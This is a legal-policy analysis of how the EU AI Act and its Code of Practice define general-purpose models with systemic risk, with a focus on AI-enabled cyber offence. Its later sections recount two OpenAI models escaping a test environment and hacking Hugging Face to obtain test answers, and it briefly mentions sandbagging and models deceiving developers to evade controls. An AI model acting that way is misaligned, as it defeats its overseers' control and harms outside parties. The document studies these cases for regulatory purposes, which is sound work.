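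A distilled model's status may depend on who made the larger model it was distilled from. The Commission gives distillation as one reason for treating everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, so a company's compact version of its own flagship could share the flagship's status. But if the compact version had its own large pre-training run, it looks more like a separate model, with its training compute counted separately. The guidelines do not settle which view applies when a company both pre-trains a small model and distils a large one into it.

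A separate small model could still qualify because of what it can do. The European Commission accepted in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks through reach, scalability or scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. That description fits a cheap hacking model that criminals can run in thousands of copies.

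Models that have high-impact capabilities but fall below the compute threshold are hard for the European Commission to find. Read literally, Article 52 requires notification of any model with high-impact capabilities. But the Commission says that, until it adopts further criteria, the duty applies only when a model crosses the compute threshold or when someone makes a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The developer of a small model therefore doesn't have to notify the Commission, which must learn about the model from its own monitoring, the scientific panel or the press.

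It is unclear whether excellence at hacking alone would be enough. Article 3(64) refers to "capabilities", without requiring a model to match the leaders at everything. Counting hacking at the level of the best models also largely avoids the main objection to counting any single ability, which is that even ordinary text generation would then qualify. However, the Commission asks whether a model is "amongst the most advanced models", which suggests an overall comparison. The better view is that the Commission could designate a general-purpose model that matched the leaders at hacking, particularly if it could work autonomously. The case for designating a model that only matched last year's leaders would be weaker, even if it could still do serious damage, because models are compared with the current leaders.

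### Does a cyber-specialised version count as the same model?

A specialised version of a model with systemic risk keeps that status, without a new calculation, if the original provider makes it through further training, whether before or after release. The provider must include the specialised version in its assessment of the original model's risks.

The one-third rule applies when another firm modifies the model. Suppose a security company trains the 400-billion-parameter model on another 10 billion tokens of hacking material. This takes about 2.4 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the original training. The company would become the provider of a new model only if it used more than 1.2 × 10^25 operations, or 500 times as much. The European Commission would then presume that the new model had high-impact capabilities, and the company would have to notify the Commission and take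 on the duties in Article 55.

A modifier often cannot know how much computation went into training the original model. If it cannot estimate the figure either, the Commission uses the relevant threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, the limit is then a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

The compute used for a modification is a poor guide to how much it changes a model's hacking ability. A short round of training can stop a model from refusing harmful requests, or teach it to use attack tools, with a tiny fraction of the original compute. The Commission describes the one-third figure as only "indicative" of its underlying test, which is whether the model has changed significantly, so it could treat a firm as a provider after a small but dangerous modification. However, it has given no example of doing so, and a Commission spokesperson told The Stack, a technology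 news site, that firms making only a small modification "should not be unduly burdened".

When the modifier is not a provider, the original laboratory is the only company with duties under Chapter V. One of the Commission's reasons for the one-third rule is that the laboratory cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. This implies that the laboratory should anticipate at least some smaller modifications, including obvious ones such as training for hacking. When a customer adapts a model through the laboratory's own online service, the laboratory may count as the modifier because it controls the weights.

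The numbers also leave a gap just below the threshold. If a model took 9 × 10^24 operations to train and another firm modifies it using 2 × 10^24 more, the total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the threshold. But the firm added less than a third of the original compute, so under the rule of thumb it is not the modified model's provider. The original company's own model is still below the threshold. Applied mechanically, the rules would require neither company to notify the Commission. The Commission could close the gap by relying on its underlying test.

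### Measuring capability directly

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, has looked for a better way than compute to identify models with systemic risk. In October 2025 the European Commission (2025) announced six studies by outside experts, on subjects including compute thresholds, capabilities and modified models. The studies do not represent the Commission's position.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest testing models on existing benchmarks. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a statistical technique called principal component analysis can reduce many scores to a few numbers. They cite earlier work in which three such numbers explained 97% of the variation between models. The regulator would use the analysis to weight each benchmark, then compare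 a model's total weighted score with that of a reference model. Models that did badly on individual benchmarks would not have to take the rest.

Hobbhahn and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example reference model but leave the choice to the regulator. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and would be a very low bar by late 2026, which supports their proposal to update the benchmarks and the reference model every six months. They also suggest measures against "sandbagging", in which a company makes its model underperform to avoid regulation.

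This method would catch models that are capable because of good data or efficient training, including distilled ones. It would be less useful for finding models that specialise in hacking, because the suggested benchmarks cover general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and machine-learning engineering, but not attacks on computer systems. A small model with exceptional hacking skill and average results elsewhere could score below the reference. Hobbhahn and colleagues recognise the general problem and warn that mathematics benchmarks alone would miss other abilities.

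Another study in the series, the Joint Research Centre's *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, comes closer to testing for danger by combining a capability trigger with safety benchmarks for particular risks, including cyber offence. This scheme would help with small hacking models only if a worrying result on the cyber benchmark could count without a high general score. A further study proposes using a model's number of users as an indicator, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. That would catch popular models but could miss an obscure model used by a criminal group, which needs only one copy.

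None of this has replaced the compute threshold. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, February 2026) reported that an internal Commission document had given the criteria for designating models a lower priority for the year.

### How many models are above the line?

In about mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 operations. It thought another 22 were probably below that threshold but could not rule them out. The 33 include GPT-4, Llama 3.1-405B, Mistral Large 2, several Chinese models, and the video generators Sora and Veo. Epoch AI counted models worldwide, so some may never have been on the EU market. The number is certainly higher now.

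Many of these figures are rough because companies often keep their training details secret. For some models, Epoch AI estimated compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. It gave an estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which is above the threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it.

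Forecasters expect the class to grow quickly if the threshold stays where it is. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, predicts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a central projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26, ten times the current threshold, by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It projects only about 11 new models in 2030 with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. A threshold tied to the largest run would therefore keep the class small, but it would also drop older models that were still useful to attackers.

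Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, no list appears to be public, and there is no sign that the Commission has designated any model. The AI Office knows more than outsiders because it receives providers' notifications. It also sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

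## Which risks does the Code of Practice name?

The Code of Practice names four "specified" systemic risks that every signatory must manage: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Under Measure 2.1 of the Safety and Security Chapter, a signatory must also search for systemic risks that its own model may pose, and it has a lot of discretion in that search.

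### The open route

The signatory first lists the risks that could stem from the model and might be systemic. It works from five broad types in Appendix 1.1, which match the five interests in Article 3(65): public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Samwald and colleagues add examples that signatories "will draw upon", including major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to the environment, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. The signatory must also take account of past incidents and near misses, what it knows about similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office or the scientific panel. The AI Office can therefore raise a risk with a signatory, but the signatory makes the first decision about it.

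The signatory then uses the essential and contributing characteristics described earlier to analyse the nature of each risk. It also analyses the risk's sources, and Appendix 1.3 lists 37 possible sources in three groups. Capabilities are things the model can do, such as hacking or planning far ahead. Propensities are things it tends to do, such as showing bias or ignoring legal duties. The third group covers the circumstances of its release and use, such as the number of users and how easily someone could strip out its safeguards. A model's skill at finding software flaws, for example, is a source rather than a risk in itself, and the risk is that somebody uses that skill in an attack.

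Finally, the signatory decides which risks are systemic. Suppose a company suspects that its chatbot harms the mental health of lonely users. Public mental health is among the examples in Appendix 1.1, so the company has to consider it. But it can drop the risk if it concludes that older, weaker chatbots do just as much harm, because the risk would then not be specific to high-impact capabilities. Torchio and Goodger (2025) consider this part of the Code particularly important to enforce. Their paper for the European Policy Centre think tank, *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, cites cases in which conversations with flattering chatbots led to delusions and self-harm.

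If the company keeps the risk on its list, it must write scenarios for how the harm could happen, analyse the risk, decide whether it is acceptable and reduce it if it is not. The same steps apply to the four specified risks.

### The four specified risks

Appendix 1.4 defines each specified risk in a short paragraph:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN):** the model enables attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials. It might make them accessible to people who previously lacked the skill, or make an attack much more damaging. The entry covers every stage from design to use.
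- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend, deceives them, copies itself or improves itself.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The drafters were especially concerned about long conversations and about people who cannot tell that someone is influencing them.

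### What specified status changes

A signatory must assess every specified risk, even cyber offence for a video generator that cannot write code. That assessment could probably be quick, because scrutiny under the Code is proportionate to the risk. The signatory may conclude that the risk is low.

The signatory must also define systemic risk tiers for each of the four named risks. These tiers are measurable levels based mainly on a model's capabilities. For a risk that the signatory identified itself, it may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Wherever it has defined tiers, it must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. Every signatory with a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk must therefore forecast how capable its models will become at supporting cyber-attacks.

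The open route also has a weaker outside check. Independent evaluators test for the risks that the signatory has identified, and the Code doesn't require them to test for a risk that the signatory has wrongly dismissed. A signatory can't avoid outside testing for cyber offence by dismissing that risk.

### How the list changed between drafts

The drafters published three drafts before the final text. The first, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (November 2024), listed six compulsory risks. Two of them, large-scale illegal discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research, no longer have their own entries. The drafters feared that automating AI research could speed up AI development unpredictably. They wrote that signatories "may" identify further risks, so doing so was optional. They had not yet settled on criteria for choosing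 risks, and asked readers which to use and how to deal with sexual abuse material.

In December 2024, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* cut the list to five by moving automated AI research into an entry called "loss of human oversight". Discrimination stayed on the list, with notes excluding deliberate misuse and lawful free expression. Signatories now had to consider a second group of risks, including privacy infringements and accidents. The drafters also published their selection criteria. Besides the legal definition and features such as speed and irreversibility, they considered whether major international frameworks recognised a risk, whether a model provider could meaningfully assess it, and whether someone had already shown that it could be at least partly assessed.

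In March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* moved discrimination to a second list, now headed "other types of risks for potential consideration in the selection of systemic risks", leaving four compulsory risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, wrote in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that providers would take up a risk from the second list only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities, and would have to define tiers only for the compulsory risks. The second draft had required signatories to define tiers for every systemic risk they identified.

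The final text of July 2025 has the same four risks:

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| CBRN | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
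| Automated AI research | Compulsory | Part of "loss of human oversight" | No separate entry | A source of risk, partly covered by loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional list | Example for the open route |

The open route became stronger when the wording changed from "potential consideration" to examples that signatories "will draw upon". But a signatory still has to decide whether discrimination is a systemic risk, while it must treat cyber offence as one. Torchio and Goodger therefore overstate the change when they write that the final version does not distinguish between systemic risks. They also suggest that discrimination became optional in the second draft, but it was still one of the five compulsory risks in that draft.

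Cyber offence stayed on the list throughout, but the drafters changed its definition. The first draft covered "offensive cyber capabilities such as vulnerability discovery or exploitation" (finding and using flaws in software). Read literally, this included a model that could find one minor bug. The second draft covered only capabilities that "could enable large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", such as automated vulnerability discovery, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and attack scaling. The drafters explained that capabilities are not risks in themselves.

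In the final text, the entry begins with the attack ("Risks from enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks") rather than the capability. Samwald and colleagues also added two ways in which a model could contribute, by significantly lowering the barriers for attackers or significantly increasing the damage they can do. In the second draft, the phrase about barriers appeared only under CBRN weapons. They also added "operational use" to the examples, so the entry now explicitly covers help with carrying out an attack as well as preparing one.

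### Does the list neglect fundamental rights?

Digital-rights groups made this complaint from the start. CDT (2024) wrote that the first draft favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over harms to rights that already had evidence. Hugging Face, which runs the largest library of open models, warned in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the same draft, that work on the listed risks would take resources from risks with stronger evidence. This criticism is now weaker for cyber offence than for loss of control, because real incidents have since provided evidence of the cyber risk.

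The dispute became much sharper in March 2025, when the drafters moved discrimination from the compulsory list of risks to the optional one. According to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, the optional list also included privacy, freedom of expression, sexual abuse material and democratic processes. It included the environment too, although CDT wrote that the draft had omitted it. The drafters did not deny that these risks were serious. Their main reasons for the change were that a systemic risk has to come from high-impact capabilities and that other laws deal better with the rest.

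CDT calls the first reason an unnecessary second hurdle. It argues that a model that has already crossed the threshold for systemic risk should not also have to pass a test for each risk. An advanced model may spread an old kind of bias much further simply because so many products use it. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter to the Commission from groups including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the 5Rights Foundation, supports this view. It cites the legislators who negotiated the Act and had protested that the third draft misread the definition.

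The text of the Act supports the drafters' position. Article 3(65) requires each systemic risk to be "specific to" high-impact capabilities, so the second requirement is in the law itself, and negotiators' later statements about their intentions cannot remove it. But "specific to" is better read as "increased by", which makes the requirement easier to meet than the drafters assumed. On that reading, whether discrimination qualifies depends on whether it gets worse as models improve.

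CDT cites research in which larger language models understood African-American English better than smaller ones but were also more prejudiced against its speakers. Hacker and colleagues found the wider evidence mixed. This evidence justifies making providers investigate discrimination, but it doesn't show that every advanced model poses a systemic risk of it. The final Code roughly reflects this position, though it relies on providers to investigate honestly.

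The drafters' second reason is less convincing. They pointed to the AI Act's rules on systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (the EU's privacy law), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms. CDT went through these laws and found gaps:

- The AI Act's strictest rules for systems apply only to high-risk ones. A product built on a biased model can fall outside them.
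- The maker of a high-risk system has to manage only the risks that it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users technical information. It usually cannot retrain another company's model.
- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from very large platforms and search engines, which many model providers do not run.
- The Digital Markets Act does not require anyone to assess risks to fundamental rights.

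There is still a case for assessing discrimination mainly in finished products. The same bias matters far more in a tool that ranks job applicants than in one that writes stories, and the model's provider may not know about either tool. The civil society letter argues that duties on product makers do not remove the provider's own duty, which is correct under Article 55. Both sets of duties are needed when a bias from training causes harm in use.

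The chairs and vice-chairs defended the chapter in a July 2025 statement, reproduced on Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They wrote of "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but did not mention discrimination. They described the link to the most advanced capabilities as the core of the Act's definition, and said they had written the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers. They also asked the Commission to state in its enforcement priorities that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. If the Commission did so and read "specific" strictly, signatories could dismiss most of the examples in Appendix 1.1, and the open route would identify few risks.

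Torchio and Goodger call the final Code an acceptable compromise but want a future revision to add discrimination to Appendix 1. Appendix 1 already includes discrimination as an example, so their proposal would have an effect only if the Commission made discrimination a specified risk.

### Does the Code go beyond the Act?

Meta refused to sign for almost the opposite reason. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced the decision in July 2025, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and that some of its measures, which he did not name, went far beyond the scope of the AI Act. The inclusion of cyber-attacks is unlikely to have been Meta's main objection, because its own 2025 safety framework already covered them, along with chemical and biological weapons.

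Meta's argument has some basis as a criticism of the list. The Act names no compulsory risks, but a signatory to the Code must assess all four even if it could show that one of them does not meet Article 3(65) for its model. The AI Office also raised doubts in a box in the second draft, noting that "systemic risk" must mean the same for every provider, including those that do not sign, and suggesting that parts of the list might belong in its guidelines instead.

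But the Act does provide for such a list. As the same box points out, Article 56 says that codes should cover the type and nature of systemic risks, and recital 116 expects the Code to help establish a "risk taxonomy". A voluntary code can also ask for more than the legal minimum, since a company that objects need not sign. Meta gains little here by refusing to sign. To leave out a listed risk, it would still have to persuade the Commission that the risk was not systemic, which would be difficult for cyber offence.

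### Whose priorities does the list follow?

Samwald and colleagues write that they chose the four risks "taking into account international approaches", as the Act instructs. Critics suspect that the companies had more influence than this suggests. According to the civil society letter, the chairs explained that the third draft adopted a framework that "many companies are already using" because they wanted to make compliance as easy as possible. The letter says that all but one of the company frameworks cited in that explanation fail to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material. A list of risks based on those frameworks would have the same gaps.

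The selection criteria support part of this suspicion. Under "established practice", a risk counted as suitable if providers, scientists or others had already shown that they could assess aspects of it. Companies could therefore make a risk more likely to be listed by working on it, which put neglected risks at a disadvantage. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a sample document from an organisation that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the third draft and secondarily on the common elements of companies' safety policies, which also shows that the two sets of ideas are compatible.

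The chairs also held dedicated workshops for model providers, and Torchio and Goodger cite a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had privileged access to the drafters. They also report that experts in the working groups complained that the Commission became less open from around the third draft, when discrimination was dropped from the compulsory list. Lobbying may have caused that change, but the timing does not prove it.

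International approaches do not clearly favour such a short list either. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, a review of the science by experts from many countries, covers bias, privacy violations and sexual abuse material as well as cyber-attacks and weapons. CDT cites it to argue that the third draft departed from an international consensus. Most of the risks that the drafters took from that consensus were ones that companies already tracked.

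However, the companies did not simply write the list. The AI Office chose chairs without financial interests in the industry. Discrimination met the published criteria in December 2024, including the one about established practice, so the stricter reading of "specific to high-impact capabilities" explains its removal from the list better than those criteria do. Harmful manipulation also stayed on the list after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its own safety framework in April 2025.

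## Does systemic risk include AI-enabled cyber-attacks?

Systemic risk includes AI-enabled cyber-attacks if they are serious enough, although the definition in Article 3(65) does not use the word "cyber". The definition covers harm to safety, public security and society as a whole, and cyber-attacks can harm all three. Recital 110 lists offensive cyber capabilities among the dangers that need attention. The Code makes "cyber offence" a specified systemic risk, which every signatory must assess. The Act's own scope still matters because companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, have only the Act to go by.

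### What the Act covers on its own

Suppose criminals use a leading model to shut down hospital computers in several EU countries. Patients miss treatment, which harms public health and safety. Disruption on that scale would probably have a significant impact on the Union market. Other criminals could repeat the attack because they can get the same model.

The harder condition to meet is that the risk must be "specific to" high-impact capabilities. The better reading of this phrase is "increased by", so the condition is met if the leading models make serious attacks appreciably more likely or more damaging. If the phrase meant "caused only by", almost no cyber-attack would qualify, because criminals were attacking hospitals long before language models existed.

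Tests suggest that hacking ability rises steeply as models improve. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, a briefing by the law firm CMS, cites results for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first kept from the public because of its hacking skills. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave it a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos completed 22 steps on average and was the only model to have finished the whole attack. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Two years earlier, according to the institute, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

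These were controlled tests, so they show what a model can do but not how likely a real attack is. However, the definition also covers harm that has not happened yet.

Recital 110 supports this reading. It states that "international approaches" have identified a need to pay attention to several risks, including offensive cyber capabilities, and gives three examples: finding flaws in software, exploiting them, and using a model in an actual operation. Strictly, this passage reports what others had identified, and it refers to a capability rather than a harm. CMS therefore goes slightly too far when it writes that the recitals refer to offensive cyber capabilities "as a relevant systemic risk".

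The opening of the recital is better evidence, though commentators quote it less. There the legislators stated as their own view that systemic risks include "disruptions of critical sectors" and negative effects on "public and economic security". A cyber-attack is the most obvious way to cause either with software. Later in the recital they added interference with critical infrastructure, and single events that set off a chain reaction affecting up to an entire city. A recital cannot extend the scope of an article, but a serious cyber-attack already fits the words of Article 3(65).

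The European Commission also thinks the Act itself covers cyber misuse. Its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2026, counts "misuse of AI in the cyber domain" among the sources of systemic risk that the Act requires leading providers to address. The footnote to that sentence quotes Article 3(65) and does not mention the Code. The plan does not bind the courts, but it matters to companies outside the Code because the Commission can fine them.

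### The wording of the Code's entry

Samwald and colleagues define cyber offence in two sentences. The first is about "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems", with critical infrastructure as an example. In the second, which opens with "This includes", they name two cases. A model can significantly lower the barriers to entry for "malicious actors", or it can significantly increase the "potential impact" of offensive cyber operations. Most of these words have a narrow and a broad reading:

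| Words | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| "enabling" | The attacker could not have carried out the attack without the model. | The model made the attack materially easier or worse. |
| "large-scale sophisticated" | A single attack must hit many targets and use advanced techniques. | Severe effects are enough for scale, a linked campaign counts as one attack, and the sophistication can come from the model. |
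| "including on critical systems" | The entry is really about critical systems. | Critical systems are one example among others. |
| "lowering the barriers to entry" | Novices gain skills that they lacked. | Attacks also become cheaper or quicker for people who already have the skills. |
| "increasing the potential impact" | Attackers can do more damage than anyone could before. | A given attacker can do appreciably more damage than before. |

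The Code also has rules for settling such doubts. In a recital to the Safety and Security Chapter, signatories accept that they must interpret its commitments in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. The drafters considered this especially important because AI develops quickly. If Appendix 1 is unclear, signatories must interpret it "in good faith", using the Act's definitions of risk and systemic risk. They must also follow any guidance from the AI Office, so the Commission could widen or narrow the accepted meaning of "cyber offence" without amending the Code.

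Under the glossary, whatever follows the word "including" is a minimum and also indicates what else belongs in the set. The rule extends to grammatical variations, so it applies to "this includes" in the second sentence.

A purposive reading is not always broad. Here the purpose is to manage *systemic* risks, so the reading cannot cover petty crime. It mainly stops a signatory from using a grammatical point to dismiss a danger that plainly meets the Act's definition.

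The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) suggests how officials may apply these rules. It deals with another part of the Code, on who inside a company should manage systemic risk, and interprets it much as a court interprets legislation. It starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, then considers the surrounding text and the purpose. It also takes account of proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a provision should have a practical effect.

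### Which reading of each phrase is better?

The second sentence of the entry expressly covers a model that merely increases the impact of an operation the attacker could have carried out anyway, which rules out the narrow reading of "enabling". Significant help to a competent attacker therefore counts.

The drafters put no "or" between "large-scale" and "sophisticated", so in ordinary English an attack must be both, just as a "long difficult exam" is both long and difficult. The surrounding text supports this reading. The entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks covers "attacks or accidents" of any size. The entry on cyber offence leaves out accidents and adds the two adjectives, which looks like a deliberate limit. Treating either adjective as sufficient would make the other almost redundant.

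The adjectives also roughly match two conditions in Article 3(65). "Large-scale" corresponds to the significant impact on the Union market, and "sophisticated" to the link with high-impact capabilities, since crude attacks rarely need a leading model. If that is their role, scale should depend on an attack's effects rather than on how many computers it hits. An attack on one company that processes card payments for half of Europe would be large-scale. Sophistication should depend on the attack rather than the attacker's skill, so an advanced attack written by a model is still within the entry when a novice runs it. The Code does not state this parallel, but it follows from the rule that signatories should resolve doubts by using the Act's definition.

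The second sentence is better read as describing two ways of enabling large-scale sophisticated attacks, because the word "this" refers back to enabling them. Read literally, it could cover more, since it mentions "offensive cyber operations" without the adjectives "large-scale" or "sophisticated", and the glossary makes the sentence part of the minimum. Any significant increase in the damage from any hacking operation would then count. The difference matters little in practice, because an attack with no significant effect on the Union market would not meet the Act's definition anyway.

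Under the glossary, signatories must at least consider attacks on critical systems, but attacks on other targets can count too. Article 3(62) of the AI Act defines "critical infrastructure" by reference to a 2022 directive, under which it means roughly the assets, networks and systems that an essential service needs. "Critical systems" must be a wider term, since the drafters gave infrastructure only as an example. It could plausibly include software that thousands of other programs depend on. However, an attack on a critical system does not automatically qualify. Briefly taking down a water company's website, for example, is an attack on an operator of critical infrastructure, but it is neither large-scale nor sophisticated.

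In economics, barriers to entry are whatever keeps newcomers out, including cost. The European Commission similarly warns in its action plan that AI can lower "the expertise, time and resources" that attackers need. This favours the broad reading. Even if it did not, the drafters joined the two branches of the sentence with "or", so the entry still covers a model that makes experienced hackers far more destructive but is useless to novices. It also covers a model that gives thousands of novices an attack that experts could already carry out. The word "potential" before "impact" means that the damage need not have happened yet.

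The word "significantly" leaves the most room for argument because the drafters did not specify a baseline. The extra ability that a model gives an attacker, which researchers call "uplift", can be large compared with having no AI but small compared with having last year's models. Article 3(65) points towards a comparison with less advanced models, since the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the leading ones. But a signatory that compares each model only with its immediate predecessor could find that no single release adds much, even if ten releases together turn a beginner into a serious threat. A good-faith reading of the entry should rule out this approach, and the AI Office could say so explicitly in guidance.

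### Attacks that fall outside the entry

An attack that is not "cyber offence" can still be a systemic risk through the open route, in which signatories search for further risks their models may pose. Samwald and colleagues tell signatories to draw on examples of risks, several of which could involve hacking, including risks to critical sectors or infrastructure, to economic security, and to privacy and personal data. Their list of capabilities that can give rise to systemic risk begins with offensive cyber capabilities and does not limit these to large-scale or sophisticated attacks.

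A flood of crude scam emails that empties the accounts of thousands of small firms is large-scale but hardly sophisticated, so it probably falls outside the entry on cyber offence. The signatory should still put it on its initial list, as a risk to economic security. Whether it stays there depends on the link to high-impact capabilities. If an old, weak model writes equally convincing emails, the risk comes off the list. If leading models can run the whole campaign by themselves, from choosing victims to moving the money, the risk stays on the list under the better reading of "specific to".

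A sophisticated theft of secrets from a single ministry may seriously harm public security, but it is not obviously large-scale. The open route can make up for narrow wording in the Code, but the risk must still meet the conditions in Article 3(65) of the Act, which include a significant impact on the Union market. The theft of electricity grid plans might well have such an impact, but the theft of diplomatic cables might have none.

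A company that has not signed does not have these two routes, and must apply the Act's definition directly to every kind of cyber-attack.

### What if the model starts the attack?

The legislators and drafters mostly had human attackers in mind. In July 2026, however, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently without being told to. They were looking for the answers to the test they were taking. In The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026), Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI called this a warning shot on two of the four specified risks, evidently loss of control and cyber offence.

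One could argue that such an attack is not cyber offence. "Enabling" normally means helping somebody else, and a model is not an obvious example of a "malicious actor". The glossary also explicitly treats models as possible attackers when it defines "insider threats" as hostile operations by "humans, AI models, and/or AI systems", but its entry on cyber offence has no similar wording.

The entry is better read as including these attacks. The phrase "malicious actors" applies only to the branch about lowering barriers, and the branch about increasing impact does not specify who carries out the operation. The glossary also defines the "use" of a model to include use by the signatory itself, so a company that runs its own model in a test is using it. The harm to the victim is the same whether a person or the model chose the target, so under a purposive reading a provider should still have to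 consider a cyber-attack that nobody ordered.

The incident can also naturally be described as a loss of control. The Code defines this as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model, so losing any one of these abilities is enough. OpenAI's staff may have been able to switch the models off at any time, but they had failed to direct them. The Code also lists "lawlessness" among the tendencies that can give rise to systemic risk. This includes acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties that a person in the same position would have. Breaking into another company's servers to cheat on a test fits that description.

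In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis of American reporting laws, Arnold and Llerena (2026) describe "loss of control" as hard to pin down and think it arguably does not fit the Hugging Face case. They note that the models could also be seen as simply using every available means to complete their task. That view is compatible with loss of control, because a model that pursues its task by means its operators tried to block is not under reliable direction, even if it has no aim of its own.

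The attack on Hugging Face was too limited to count as large-scale, but the Code still covers the danger because a signatory has to assess what could happen as well as what has happened. The signatory's cyber tests and loss-of-control tests should therefore both cover the possibility that the model might attack an outsider on its own initiative. Cyber tests that measured only how much the model helps human hackers would miss this, as would loss-of-control tests that measured only whether the model resists shutdown.

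A model can also do damage by accident, for instance by deleting a customer's database during an attempted repair. This is not an attack, and the drafters did not extend cyber offence to accidents. It could come under loss of control or, if serious enough, under the open route as a major accident.

Whether the rules apply to a model that is still being tested is a separate question. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and legal experts were asking whether the Act needed updating because of doubts about its exemption for research and testing. Those doubts did not concern the definition of systemic risk.

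### Laws that set a number

Several American states use figures where the EU uses words such as "significant". Arnold and Llerena compare California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which all require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, with thresholds ranging from bodily injury to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

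California's law, signed in 2025, also uses 50 people and $1 billion to define "catastrophic risk", the nearest equivalent to systemic risk. The harm must come from a single incident. For cyber-attacks, the definition covers only a model that acts with no meaningful human oversight. That clause therefore does not cover a criminal who directs a model step by step, although the EU Code seems aimed mainly at such criminals.

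EU law has a wider reach because it sets no numerical threshold. If criminals used one model to extort €300,000 from each of 2,000 firms, the total loss would be €600 million. With no deaths, the campaign would fall below the Californian figures even if a court treated it as one incident, but it could still have a significant impact on the Union market. EU law can also take account of harms that are hard to price, such as the loss of state secrets or of public trust in an election system, as long as they also have a significant effect on the market.

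The Hugging Face attack shows how a high harm threshold can defeat the purpose of a reporting rule. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the state laws required OpenAI to report the attack, because it caused limited financial loss and no injuries. Only the provision on deception might still have applied, and they found each part of it open to dispute. They argue that a threshold of mass harm mostly produces reports about events everyone already knows about.

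Commentators on EU law also disagree about whether this attack was reportable under the AI Act. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks it was. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks it probably was not, because of the exemption for testing before release. Reporting has its own legal test in the EU, so whether the attack was reportable does not determine what counts as a systemic risk.

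Because EU law doesn't define "significant" with a number, two laboratories with equally capable models could reach opposite conclusions about whether a risk is significant, and neither would be obviously wrong. A developer in California can at least ask whether an attack might plausibly cause $1 billion in damage, although the answer would be a rough guess. The uncertainty matters more in the EU because the penalties are much larger. According to CMS, a violation of California's law costs at most $1 million, while the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover.

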